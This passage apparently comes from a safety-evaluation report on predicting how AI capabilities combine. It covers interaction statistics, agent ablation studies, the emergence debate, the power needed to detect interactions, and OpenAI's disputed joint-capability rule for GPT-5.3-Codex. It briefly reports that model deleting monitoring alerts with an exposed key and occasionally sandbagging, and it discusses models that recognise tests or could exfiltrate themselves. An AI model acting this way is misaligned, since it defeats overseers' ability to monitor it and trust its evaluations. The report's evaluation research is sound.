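| 99% | 90% | 56% |
| 90% | 99% | 56% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Improving either skill alone adds about 21 percentage points to the success rate. Improving both adds about 56, which is 13 more than the sum of the separate gains. Each improvement multiplies the success rate by about 1.61, and the two together multiply it by 1.61 × 1.61, or about 2.59. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the two effects are perfectly additive on a logarithmic scale.

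Changing the scale on which harm is measured can't make a pure combination hazard additive. The harm is zero with neither capability and with either one alone, so an additive rule predicts zero for the two together on any scale. Anyone who knows that the harm requires both capabilities can still predict the hazard easily.

The ten-step prediction depends on the steps being independent. If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time and all its failures occur in the same runs, for example because it misread the instructions, it will complete the task 90% of the time. It will never complete the task if each step fails in a different tenth of the runs. At 99% per step, the whole task succeeds between 90% and 99% of the time, however the failures are related. Success rates for single steps therefore predict success on the whole task much better when they are very high.

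### Harsanyi dividends

With three or more components, it helps to divide a joint result into the contributions of each component, pair and larger group. The Harsanyi dividend, named after the economist John Harsanyi, is the part of a group's result that its smaller groups don't account for. Write v(A) for the score with only component A, and v(∅) for the score with none. For two components, the dividend is the interaction effect defined at the start:

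d(A, B) = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

For three components, it is

d(A, B, C) = v(A, B, C) − v(A, B) − v(A, C) − v(B, C) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(∅)

*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) measured all eight scores needed to calculate a three-way dividend. An agent translated 400 mathematical statements into Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. The researchers switched three tools on and off: feedback from Lean's compiler, which reports errors (F), a search for definitions (S), and draft translations from a smaller specialised model (T). The table gives the share of translations that compiled and kept the original meaning, and the dividends calculated from those shares.

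| Tools | Faithful translations | Dividend, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | |
| F | 61.25% | +41.50 |
| S | 33.00% | +13.25 |
| T | 24.50% | +4.75 |
| F and S | 62.00% | −12.50 |
| F and T | 58.75% | −7.25 |
| S and T | 36.00% | −1.75 |
| F, S and T | 60.50% | +2.75 |

For feedback and search, the calculation is 62.00 − 61.25 − 33.00 + 19.75 = −12.50. The starting score plus all seven dividends equals the score with every tool, 60.50%. Adding only the three separate gains to the starting score would have predicted 79.25%.

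The researchers report a slightly smaller interaction between feedback and search, −11.1 points, because they average across the settings with and without draft translations. They report average effects of 32.3 points for feedback, 6.8 for search and 0.9 for drafts.

A plausible explanation for the negative interaction is that search and feedback both rely on the same installed Lean library, so the compiler's error messages already reveal much of what a search would find. Once the agent had feedback, search added only about one point, although it cut compiler calls by 27% to 30%. Someone who understood the tools could have predicted that their benefits would overlap, but predicting by how much is harder. Independent action, the toxicologists' rule for combining independent chances, gives about 70% for all three tools, which is closer than 79% but still too high.

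### All 32 subsets of five components

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) ran a larger experiment of the same kind with five parts of an agent's scaffolding: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning, and reflection, in which the model is prompted to review its own work. Liu tested all 32 combinations with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 100 questions that require facts from more than one document. Scores ran from 0 to 1.

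Liu then fitted a formula that adds up one fixed effect for each component. It explained 91.6% of the variation in scores (measured by R-squared). A second formula, with an extra term for every pair of components, explained 93.7%. To test prediction, Liu left out one combination at a time, fitted each formula to the other 31, and used it to predict the missing score. The simple formula explained 87.2% of the variation in the left-out scores, and the pairwise one only 74.8%. The pairwise formula estimates 16 numbers from about 32 scores, so some of the interactions it finds are likely to be noise.

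Liu concludes that interference between components can be predicted from their individual effects alone, but the experiment supports a weaker claim. Whether the agent had tool use explains about 86% of the variation, partly because the tool-use component also told the agent how to submit an answer. The fixed effects of the other four components explain only about 40% of the remaining variation.

The fixed effects are also averages over all the combinations, so Liu could calculate them only after testing combinations. A developer who tested each component alone would have had less to work with. Adding those separate gains to the starting score gives these predictions for the agent with all five components:

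| Model | Predicted from separate tests | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The same rule overestimated the smaller model by more than half and slightly underestimated the larger one.

Some components that did harm in one setting helped in another. Adding structured reasoning to an agent with only tool use lowered its score from 0.284 to 0.217, but adding it to an agent that also had planning and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. These scores came from a single run. When Liu repeated some of the combinations ten times, the one that had scored 0.254 averaged only 0.170, so luck probably explains much of the effect. None of the 20 largest anomalies of this type was statistically significant on its own after Liu corrected for the number of comparisons.

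Adding reflection to tool use also had opposite effects in the two models, lowering the 8B model's score by 0.072 and raising the 70B model's by the same amount. Over ten runs, the 8B model's score still fell, but by only 0.040. Liu ran the 70B model only once, and the two models differ in more than size.

Liu also found a possible three-way effect. Structured reasoning and reflection each made the small tool-using agent worse, but together they did little damage. The three-way dividend was 0.175, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.352, and Liu calls the result exploratory. On a set of maths problems, the dividend was close to zero. For the 70B model it was −0.054, so a developer who had relied on the small model would have predicted the wrong sign.

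Stepwise testing did better on the maths problems than Liu suggests. Liu's scores rise from 0.22 with tool use to 0.33 when reflection is added, and then to 0.43, the best result, when structured reasoning is added. These scores contradict Liu's claim that adding one component at a time would stop too early because every addition to tool use makes it worse.

In both Liu's experiment and the Lean study, one component produced most of the improvement. The Lean interactions make sense given what the tools do, but Liu has not confirmed why the components interfere. Both studies used harmless tasks, and Liu's main models are small by current standards. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a more capable model, the agent scored about the same with tool use alone as with all five components. Interference may therefore fade as models improve, but this is a guess based on a few models, and it is not evidence about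 dangerous capabilities.

### When good separate scores mislead

Gains from separate improvements can add up on one measure of a system and fall short on another. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, studied systems that look up documents and use them to answer questions. They predicted a combined gain of 47% from the three best separate improvements to the search, but the full system gained only 17%. Across 17 combinations, the shortfall ranged from 7% to 72% of the predicted gain, with a median of 41%. They also used separate gains to predict a 28% improvement in how faithfully the answers followed the documents, and the best system improved by 32%.

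The separate scores were much more misleading in *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026). The researchers taught small language models simple skills, such as shifting a row of digits or swapping neighbouring ones, and stored each skill as a separately trained block of input. Most skills worked well alone, so multiplying their success rates would predict a high joint score. When a model had to apply two skills in a single call, average accuracy was at most 7.6%. When it applied one skill, wrote down the result and applied the other in a second call, accuracy was 88% to 100%.

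Training a skill alongside a partner skill raised their joint accuracy in one call to 98% on one model and 95% on another. When the partner was replaced with another version of the same skill, which scored at least 90% alone, joint accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. No test of the skills alone would have shown which pairs would work together.

This is an unusual way to add skills to a model, and the tasks were very simple, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to the skills a large model learns in ordinary training. The difference between one call and two is more relevant to safety testing, because a tester who allowed only one call would have found almost no joint ability, even though a user could have restored it with very basic scaffolding.

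### The dispute over sudden emergence

There is an older dispute about whether AI abilities appear without warning as models grow. In 2022 researchers defined emergent abilities as those that small models lack and large ones have, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from small models. If dangerous abilities emerged this way, a larger model might have one that its developer didn't expect.

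Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the models. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text. If it gets each token right with probability p, and all L tokens must be right for the answer to count, the success rate is about pᴸ, as in the ten-step task. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

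"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models on arithmetic. Performance improved smoothly with model size when it was scored by how much of each answer was wrong. Even the small models did better than chance under strict scoring, which credits only fully correct answers, when the test included many more questions. The paper's formula for predicting accuracy treats the tokens in an answer as independent. They aren't really, as the paper notes, but the formula still matched the general pattern.

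This was good evidence that many jumps were predictable, but not that the joint effects were additive. Schaeffer confused the two claims when he told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". In the ten-step task, smooth progress on each step still produces a joint gain larger than the sum of the separate gains. All-or-nothing scoring may also be the right measure of danger. An attacker who needs all ten steps gains little from a model that reliably gets nine right, even though forecasters should watch for that partial success.

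Other researchers in 2023 tried to predict how skills combine. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), a study of image generators, includes a simple model of learning. Suppose a system has probability p of learning each skill in each period of training and never forgets one. The probability that it has all n skills after t periods is (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ. The following figures assume that p is 0.1:

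| Periods of training | Has one given skill | Has all five skills |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 12% |
| 20 | 88% | 52% |
| 40 | 99% | 93% |

The ability to combine five skills seems to appear late and quickly, although each skill develops gradually. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) predicts how fast the ability to combine skills grows with scale. If a model is reasonably good at single skills, a model of ten times the scale should be about as good at pairs, and one of a hundred times the scale at groups of four. The prediction depends on assumptions about how text combines skills, but researchers can test it.

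Later work found jumps in performance that persist under better scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), models' scores on two sets of exam questions began to improve only once training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level. Two continuous measures of performance showed the same threshold.

Chance also affects whether a model gains a capability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many small models that differed only in their random starting points, and partly retrained copies of larger ones. At some sizes, the results fell into two clusters, successes and failures, even on continuous measures. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. If researchers train only one model of each size, as they usually do with expensive models,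 this gradual rise can look like a sudden jump.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of randomness within training. They studied small language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten random starting points for each size. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at different times in different models, and earlier on average in larger ones. This ability is a small example of a combination, because a model needed both a way to look at the previous token and a way to copy an earlier one.

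A developer might be able to predict how likely models of a given size are to gain an ability without knowing whether a particular model will. If 30% of models of that size learn a dangerous skill, finding one that lacks it is only weak evidence that the next will lack it too.

The dispute over sudden jumps in ability has narrowed since 2023. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of measure explains some of these jumps but not all of them. It is still unclear which jumps reflect a real change inside the model. Researchers can predict training loss well but have much more trouble predicting specific abilities, as *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains.

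### What would be hard to foresee

A harm is much harder to predict if it uses a route that nobody listed. Liu's 32 tests cover every combination of five components, but they can't show what a sixth would do. In OpenAI's exercise, GPT-5.3-Codex took such a route when it used an exposed key to delete the alerts. Cases like this show that testers miss routes, but not how often. The experiments in this section couldn't measure that either, because the researchers chose all the components in advance.

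Predictions can also fail because the way capabilities combine changes with scale. Liu's reversal between the 8B and 70B models is a tentative example. Levy and colleagues provide better evidence, although they varied the number of documents instead of the size of the model. A simple design was best with 5,000 and 15,000 documents, but a more elaborate one was better from 25,000 onwards, by 13.7% at 200,000. The simple design's score fell steadily as the collection grew, while the elaborate design's score stayed roughly flat. Someone who had measured both at several sizes could have predicted the crossover, but testing only at 5,000 documents would have led to the wrong choice for larger collections.

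In Irregular's cyber tests, multiplying the single-skill scores overestimated the performance of GPT-5.3-Codex but not that of GPT-6 Astra. This may be a similar change in much more capable models, and it is a reason to check a prediction rule on several generations of models before relying on it for the next.

Prediction is hardest when a model adapts to the test. If a model can do each of the ten steps 99% of the time but deliberately succeeds only 90% of the time, which is called sandbagging, testers will predict that it completes the task 35% of the time when it could do so 90% of the time. Running more tests would make their estimate more precise without correcting this error. None of these experiments shows a model sandbagging, and their tasks gave the models no obvious reason to hide their abilities. Apollo's finding that GPT-5.3-Codex occasionally sandbagged makes this a realistic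 concern, but nobody has measured how much sandbagging would distort a prediction about combined capabilities.

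## Whether evaluations can detect interactions

With the same number of tests, an interaction between two AI capabilities is harder to measure precisely than the effect of one capability. For example, a gardener can test a fertiliser by comparing plants that get it with plants that don't. To find out whether it works better in sun than in shade, she has to make that comparison once in sun and once in shade, with half the plants each time, and then compare the two results. Each result is less precise than the single comparison, and the difference between them contains the errors of both.

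### Why interactions need more runs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80% power at a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. To reach that power, the true effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate, which is the typical size of the estimate's random error.

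A factorial design tests every combination of the factors studied. The simplest has four equal groups of runs: neither capability, A only, B only and both. The main effect of A is the average result with A minus the average without it. The interaction is A's effect with B minus A's effect without B.

With N runs in total and a standard deviation of σ for a single run, the standard error is 2σ/√N for the main effect and 4σ/√N for the interaction. The interaction's standard error is twice as large because estimating an interaction means comparing four quarters of the data instead of two halves. Halving a standard error takes four times as many runs, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as many runs as detecting the main effect, and detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times as many. The statistician Andrew Gelman made this point in *You need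 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018).

For tasks that a model either passes or fails, σ is about 0.5 when the success rate is near 50%. The totals for 80% power are then:

| Effect to detect | Total runs |
|---|---|
| Main effect of 10 percentage points | 784 |
| Interaction of 10 points | 3,136 |
| Interaction of 5 points | 12,544 |

A tester who planned for the main effect and stopped at 784 runs would have about 29% power to detect the 10-point interaction and 10% to detect the 5-point one. Even a significant result would misstate the size of the 5-point interaction, because an estimate would have to be at least 14 points to be significant. Gelman calculates that, at 10% power, significant estimates are on average more than three times the true effect.

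A result that isn't significant is also easy to misread as evidence of no interaction. With 784 runs, the 95% confidence interval extends about 14 percentage points either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero doesn't rule out an interaction that adds 10 points to the rate of harm. For judging safety, the upper end of the interval is more useful than a statement that the test found no interaction.

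Another common mistake is to infer an interaction because one effect is statistically significant and another isn't. Suppose a tool raises the rate of harm by 12 points in one model and 8 points in another, each with a standard error of 5. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between them is 4 points with a standard error of about 7, which is hardly any evidence that the models respond differently. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this mistake among the reasons so many small studies seem to find interactions.

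### What repeated tasks do to the sample

These totals are correct only if the runs are independent, but testers usually run each of a limited set of tasks several times. Suppose the 784 runs are eight attempts at each of 98 tasks, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.5, or 4.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 174 independent runs.

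Testers can recover much of this loss by giving all four groups the same tasks. A hard task then lowers every group's score, so its difficulty largely cancels out when testers compare the groups' scores. But the interaction may be stronger on some tasks than on others, and testers can reduce the resulting error only by using more tasks.

Adding models doesn't solve the problem either. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 465 code changes written by AI agents, used three models as reviewers. Pooling their results would have tripled the apparent sample size but added far less information, because a change that is hard for one model to review is usually hard for the others.

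*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) shows how expensive independent observations can be. It measured score changes in 27 independent series of revisions to an agent's scaffolding, which was enough to detect an average change of about 6.4 to 6.7 points with 80% power. Unlimited repeat tests of the same versions would have lowered this to 5.9 or 2.1 points, depending on the assumption made about the noise. Running 126 series would cost about $85,000 and, by the same calculation, detect a change of about 3 points. Detecting an interaction of 3 points would take four times as many series, at a cost of about $340,000.

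### Large hazards need few runs

The sixteenfold figure assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. That is reasonable for a drug that works somewhat better in one group of patients than another, but in a combination hazard the interaction can be larger than the main effect. In the "both needed" pattern described at the start, the harm occurs in 40% of runs when both capabilities are present and never otherwise. Capability A has an effect of 0 points without B and 40 points with B, so its main effect is the average, 20 points, and the interaction is the difference, 40 points.

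Gelman (2023) works through the same numbers in a follow-up post. The interaction has twice the standard error of the main effect but is also twice as large, so both need the same number of runs. Because the required sample size depends so much on the interaction's pattern, *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* sorts interactions into 12 types and recommends sample sizes for each.

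The comparison is less favourable if a tester has already studied B only in models that have A. Suppose 100 runs gave her 80% power to detect B's effect in those models, and she adds two groups of 50 runs without A. By Data Colada's calculation, she has only 51% power to detect the interaction, even if B does nothing without A. If B keeps 30% of its effect without A, she needs 800 runs in total for 80% power.

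Often, though, a tester only wants to know whether a combination can cause harm. One clear case shows that it can, so she doesn't need to estimate the interaction. If the harm appears in 30% of runs once the right combination is present, twelve independent runs have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.7¹²) of finding it at least once. Testing each of the 45 pairs among ten capabilities twelve times would take 540 runs, fewer than the 784 needed to measure a single main effect of 10 points.

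A small number of test runs can reveal a dangerous interaction only if the harm is fairly common and doesn't occur without the combination. If the harm appeared in 1% of runs, an evaluator would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, by the rule of three. If some harm occurred even without the combination, the evaluator would have to compare rates, which takes more runs. The runs also have to be independent, and twelve runs without harm are weak evidence of safety if the model recognised the test every time.

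Some large interactions are obvious without statistics. In the trade-records benchmark described earlier, Zhang and colleagues left the important steps to the model and scored accuracy instead of format. They also tried each change alone, but the real differences between seven models appeared only with both.

### Choosing which combinations to test

For a large hazard, the hard part is choosing which combination to test. Ten capabilities make 45 pairs, 120 triples and 1,024 subsets, counting the one with no capabilities. Testing every subset twelve times would take 12,288 runs, and each added capability would double that.

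For smaller interactions, separate experiments on all 45 pairs would take even more runs, 141,120 in total at 3,136 per pair. A full factorial design needs far fewer because every run provides information about every pair. About three runs of each of the 1,024 subsets would estimate all 45 interactions as precisely as the separate experiments.

But with 45 tests at the 5% level, the tester should expect about two false alarms even if no capabilities interact. Using a significance level strict enough to prevent most of these raises the number of runs required to about 6,700. The design also averages over the other capabilities, so it underestimates the danger of a pair that is dangerous only alongside a third. Detecting a three-way interaction of 10 points takes about 12,500 runs, because its standard error is twice that of a two-way interaction.

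Testing every combination is practical when each check is quick and always gives the same answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues checked a small program against all 1,024 combinations of simulated faults (*A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes*, 2026). They also designed an experiment to test whether adding capabilities to a working agent system changes how it responds to extra computing capacity, but have not yet run it.

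In their study of document-search systems, Levy and colleagues considered eight design choices, most with several options, which made 30,720 combinations. They estimated that testing them all would take more than 40,000 hours of GPU time and $600,000 in model fees, so they selected 242 that would let them estimate every pairwise interaction. They then dropped 63 that used a slow component with no measurable benefit, and another 12 failed, which left 167.

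Those 167 results were too few to estimate every pairwise interaction without further assumptions. A formula that includes every pair has 232 unknowns: one for the baseline, 22 for the separate effects and 209 for the pairs. Levy and colleagues instead relied on the comparisons of predicted and actual gains described earlier. They also tested one suspected interaction by running all 20 combinations of two design choices, and confirmed that it was real but small. A broad search can suggest interactions to measure in a focused experiment.

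### Covering arrays

Software testers have a cheaper way to search. A covering array is a list of tests that includes every setting of every pair, or of every larger group of a chosen size, at least once. Four tests are enough for every pair of three switches:

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

For any two switches, the table includes tests with both off, both on, and each one on alone. With ten switches, six tests cover every pair: one with all switches off and five with six switches on each. About a dozen tests cover every triple, while testing every subset would take 1,024.

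The method relies on failures involving few factors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has studied this in thousands of software failure reports. One failure it describes occurs only when an altitude is zero and a volume is below 2.2, so a test of either condition alone would miss it. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing*, one or two factors cause most failures, and three or more cause progressively fewer. NIST's *Our Research Program* puts the largest number of factors in a failure at six.

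LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that in one web server, single factors acting alone caused about 40% of failures, pairs caused another 30%, and combinations of three brought the total to almost 90%. Testing every pair of factors would therefore have missed up to about 30% of the failures, and testing every triple up to about 10%.

These figures are encouraging but may not apply to AI. Ordinary software has settings that testers can list, while an AI model may have capabilities that nobody has named. Failure reports also include only failures that people noticed and traced to a cause, and a failure that needs six conditions at once is probably harder to trace than one that needs two.

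AI results also vary from run to run, so one run of each test isn't enough. Running each of the six tests for ten switches twelve times would take 72 runs and give about a 99% chance of catching any given pair that causes harm in 30% of runs, provided that the other switches don't suppress it. Evaluators would then have to find which pair caused the harm, because a test with six switches on contains 15 pairs that could be responsible.

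If a harm depends only on certain capabilities being present, testers can check for it with one test that turns everything on, although the extra tools could make the harm rarer. They don't need a covering array, which is a set of tests that together include every on/off combination for any small group of capabilities. Covering arrays are most useful when the harm also depends on something being absent, such as a monitoring tool.

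### Why capabilities are harder to study than tools

Testers can disconnect a model's search engine, but they can't simply switch off its ability to plan, because planning depends on the same learned weights as the rest of the model's behaviour. Telling the model to think only one step ahead can change its behaviour but doesn't remove the ability, and the model may not follow the instruction. Using an older model that plans badly doesn't isolate planning either, because that model is probably also worse at reasoning, writing code and following instructions.

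Capabilities also tend to rise together across models, which makes their effects hard to separate. Gringras cites research showing that even safety scores correlate strongly with general capability. Suppose that of 100 models, 45 have both capabilities, 45 have neither, 5 have only A and 5 have only B. A researcher would need about 2.8 times as many models with this split to estimate the interaction as precisely as with 100 models divided evenly among the four groups. If the split were 49, 49, 1 and 1, she would need about 13 times as many.

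If every model tested has both capabilities A and B or neither, an evaluator can't estimate their interaction. She might find that models with both cause more harm than models with neither, but she couldn't tell whether A, B or the combination was responsible. More runs of the same models wouldn't help. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem when they let a model choose whether to retry or skip a failed request. It never skipped in 120 episodes, so they couldn't measure what difference the choice made.

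Supplying a capability is often easier than removing one. A tester could split the runs into four groups, in which the model is given a good plan, told that it is being tested, both, or neither. This resembles the earlier method of giving models the correct answers to prerequisite tasks. The experiment could show whether better planning would make the model more dangerous, and whether that effect depends on the model knowing about the test. But following a supplied plan is easier than revising one when circumstances change, so the experiment could understate what a model that was better at planning would do.

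### Power in current studies of agents

Recent studies of AI agents increasingly report their power, which is often low even for effects simpler than interactions. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, studied an agent that writes programs to find patterns in DNA. Its scaffold made it follow the scientific method by stating hypotheses, predicting results and explaining its mistakes. Smith removed or changed parts of the scaffold and ran each version ten times. The table gives the power for four of the comparisons, with scores mostly between 0.8 and 0.9:

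| Comparison | Observed gap | Power with 10 runs each | Runs per version for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt and full scaffold | 0.088 | 98% | 5 |
| Minimal prompt and no scaffold, with only a total score as feedback | 0.068 | 86% | 9 |
| Detailed feedback and only a total score, both without the scaffold | 0.038 | 40% | 27 |
| Minimal prompt and no scaffold | 0.029 | 26% | 45 |

The experiment could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.063. Smith reports that removing single components typically made a difference of 0.01 to 0.04, and the experiment had only about a 7% chance of detecting a gap of 0.01. These calculations use the observed gaps. If the true gaps were smaller, the chance of detecting them was lower still.

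None of these comparisons measures an interaction. To detect an interaction of 0.038 between two components, Smith would have needed about 54 runs of each of four versions, or 216 in total. One run of the full scaffold used about 111 million tokens, so that many runs would have made the project much larger.

Smith dealt with the low statistical power by comparing each version with pools of single attempts by the same model, which were large enough to detect gaps of 0.015 to 0.030. These comparisons support the main finding that the full scaffold did worse than repeated single attempts, but they don't show how the scaffold's parts interact. The study also covers parts of a scaffold, which are much easier to remove than capabilities.

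Studies that involve people can be smaller still. In *Insights Generator* (2026), sixteen experts tried to improve an agent, eight using each of two AI tools for analysing its failures. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the tools only if the true difference was at least about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large. The observed difference was 1.06 standard deviations, and the researchers acknowledge that the study was underpowered.

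*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a study of how agents use different software interfaces, had only eight groups of tasks for studying interactions between models and interfaces. It therefore treats the interaction results as unconfirmed and uses them to help interpret its main findings.

Calculating statistical power before running an experiment, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises, could help. The paper cites an example by Miller in which collecting more responses lowered the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. That reduction would make many comparisons between two models more informative, but a 5-point interaction would still be too small to detect reliably.

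## Whether safety rules can depend on two capabilities at once

A developer that thinks a harm depends on two capabilities may require safeguards only for models that have both. This exempts models with just one, but it works only if the developer can measure both capabilities. A summer camp might similarly hire a lifeguard only if its pool is deep and some of the children can't swim. If nobody has tested the children, the camp could leave a deep pool unguarded.

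OpenAI faced this problem in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as having High cyber capability. Its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, attach several safeguards to that level. One is protection against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) when OpenAI's own staff use the model on a large scale. OpenAI argued that this requirement did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex because the model had not shown long-range autonomy.

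### OpenAI's joint condition

OpenAI was concerned that a model might copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage its research. To succeed, the model would need the propensity to try, strong hacking skills, and other capabilities such as long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had the propensity or the autonomy. It therefore explained in the model's system card that misalignment safeguards are needed when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous and promised to make this meaning clearer in later versions.

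OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxies such as Terminal-Bench, which tests how well agents complete tasks on a computer's command line. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on the benchmark's second version, up from 64% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Without a threshold for long-range autonomy, these scores can't show whether either model has it.

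The other evidence in the system card was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI thought its own network exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. It was probably more autonomous than earlier models, but nobody knew by how much.

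OpenAI applied different standards of evidence to the two capabilities. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule this out, but that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of such autonomy. thezvi argues that a developer should treat any capability it can't rule out as present. By that standard, OpenAI would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

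OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, and took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. But the monitoring wasn't in real time, so it couldn't stop harm as it occurred. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use.

### The dispute over California's SB 53

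SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its framework, and therefore the law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. The group argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

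Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. He accused OpenAI of claiming ambiguity instead of admitting it hadn't followed its plan. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law. The company said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in the proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this judgment.

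The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The same reporter's July article on the dispute, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), mentioned no finding by the state. The penalty would be small for a company of OpenAI's size, at most $1 million per violation according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's case. Gallagher also points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model's release.

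The text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) favors the critics, though not overwhelmingly. For each level of capability, a table lists the threshold, the risk and the required safeguards. The description of the risk includes the words "in conjunction with", but the safeguard has no such condition. OpenAI can reasonably reply that a safeguard is unnecessary if the risk it addresses can't arise.

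However, another table in the framework covers long-range autonomy separately. The proposed response is a report on misalignment safeguards for any model with High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If the separate cyber requirement also applied only to autonomous models, it would add very little.

The framework also lists a model's lack of autonomy among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that it is protected against misalignment. OpenAI could therefore have accepted that the requirement applied, and then argued in a safeguards report that GPT-5.3-Codex wasn't autonomous enough to cause the harm. In practice, the two sides disagree about the burden of proof. The critics read the framework as requiring OpenAI to show that the model lacked autonomy, while OpenAI reads it as requiring the safeguards only once there was evidence that the model was autonomous.

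### Why the weaker test matters most

A rule that requires positive results on two tests can't catch a larger share of dangerous models than the weaker test does alone. Suppose a developer's cyber tests identify 95% of models with High cyber capability, and its autonomy tests identify 60% of models with long-range autonomy. Among models with both capabilities, the joint rule would catch between 55% and 60%, depending on how often both tests miss the same model. Even perfect cyber tests would raise this only to 60%. A rule based on cyber capability alone would catch 95% of these models, but it would also apply to models that lack autonomy.

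Safeguards make models more expensive to run. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If most models with strong hacking skills could work for only a few minutes without help, a rule that required safeguards only for those that could work alone for longer could, with good tests, save a lot of money and add very little risk.

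When tests are poor, doubt about one capability can lead a developer to drop safeguards that depend on two. Suppose the developer thinks a model has a 90% chance of High cyber capability and a 40% chance of long-range autonomy. The chance that it has both is between 30% and 40%. If the rule requires safeguards only when each capability is more likely than not, the developer can omit them despite this substantial risk. If the rule instead requires safeguards until the developer rules out at least one capability, they stay on unless the developer makes an inability argument with the necessary evidence.

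A joint rule can also discourage a developer from improving its tests. If the developer needs no safeguards until a test shows autonomy, a better test can only add to its obligations. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lack dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But under a joint rule, a developer can avoid the safeguards by declaring either capability absent.

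OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for a "High" threat, such as a cyberattack. A model that meets this definition for cyberattacks can already carry out a serious attack by itself, so OpenAI has no safety margin if it waits for proof of this ability before adding misalignment safeguards.

### Three ways to treat an unmeasured capability

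A developer that can't measure one of the two capabilities can assume it is absent, assume it is present, or lower the threshold for the other. The following example uses invented figures to show how these choices differ.

Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps. A model's cyber skill is its chance of completing a step in one attempt. Its autonomy is the number of attempts it can make at each step before it loses track of the attack. The model's developer can measure its skill but not its autonomy. The developer considers a model dangerous if it has at least a 50% chance of completing the whole attack, and the developer's rule requires safeguards for autonomous models with a skill of 80% or more.

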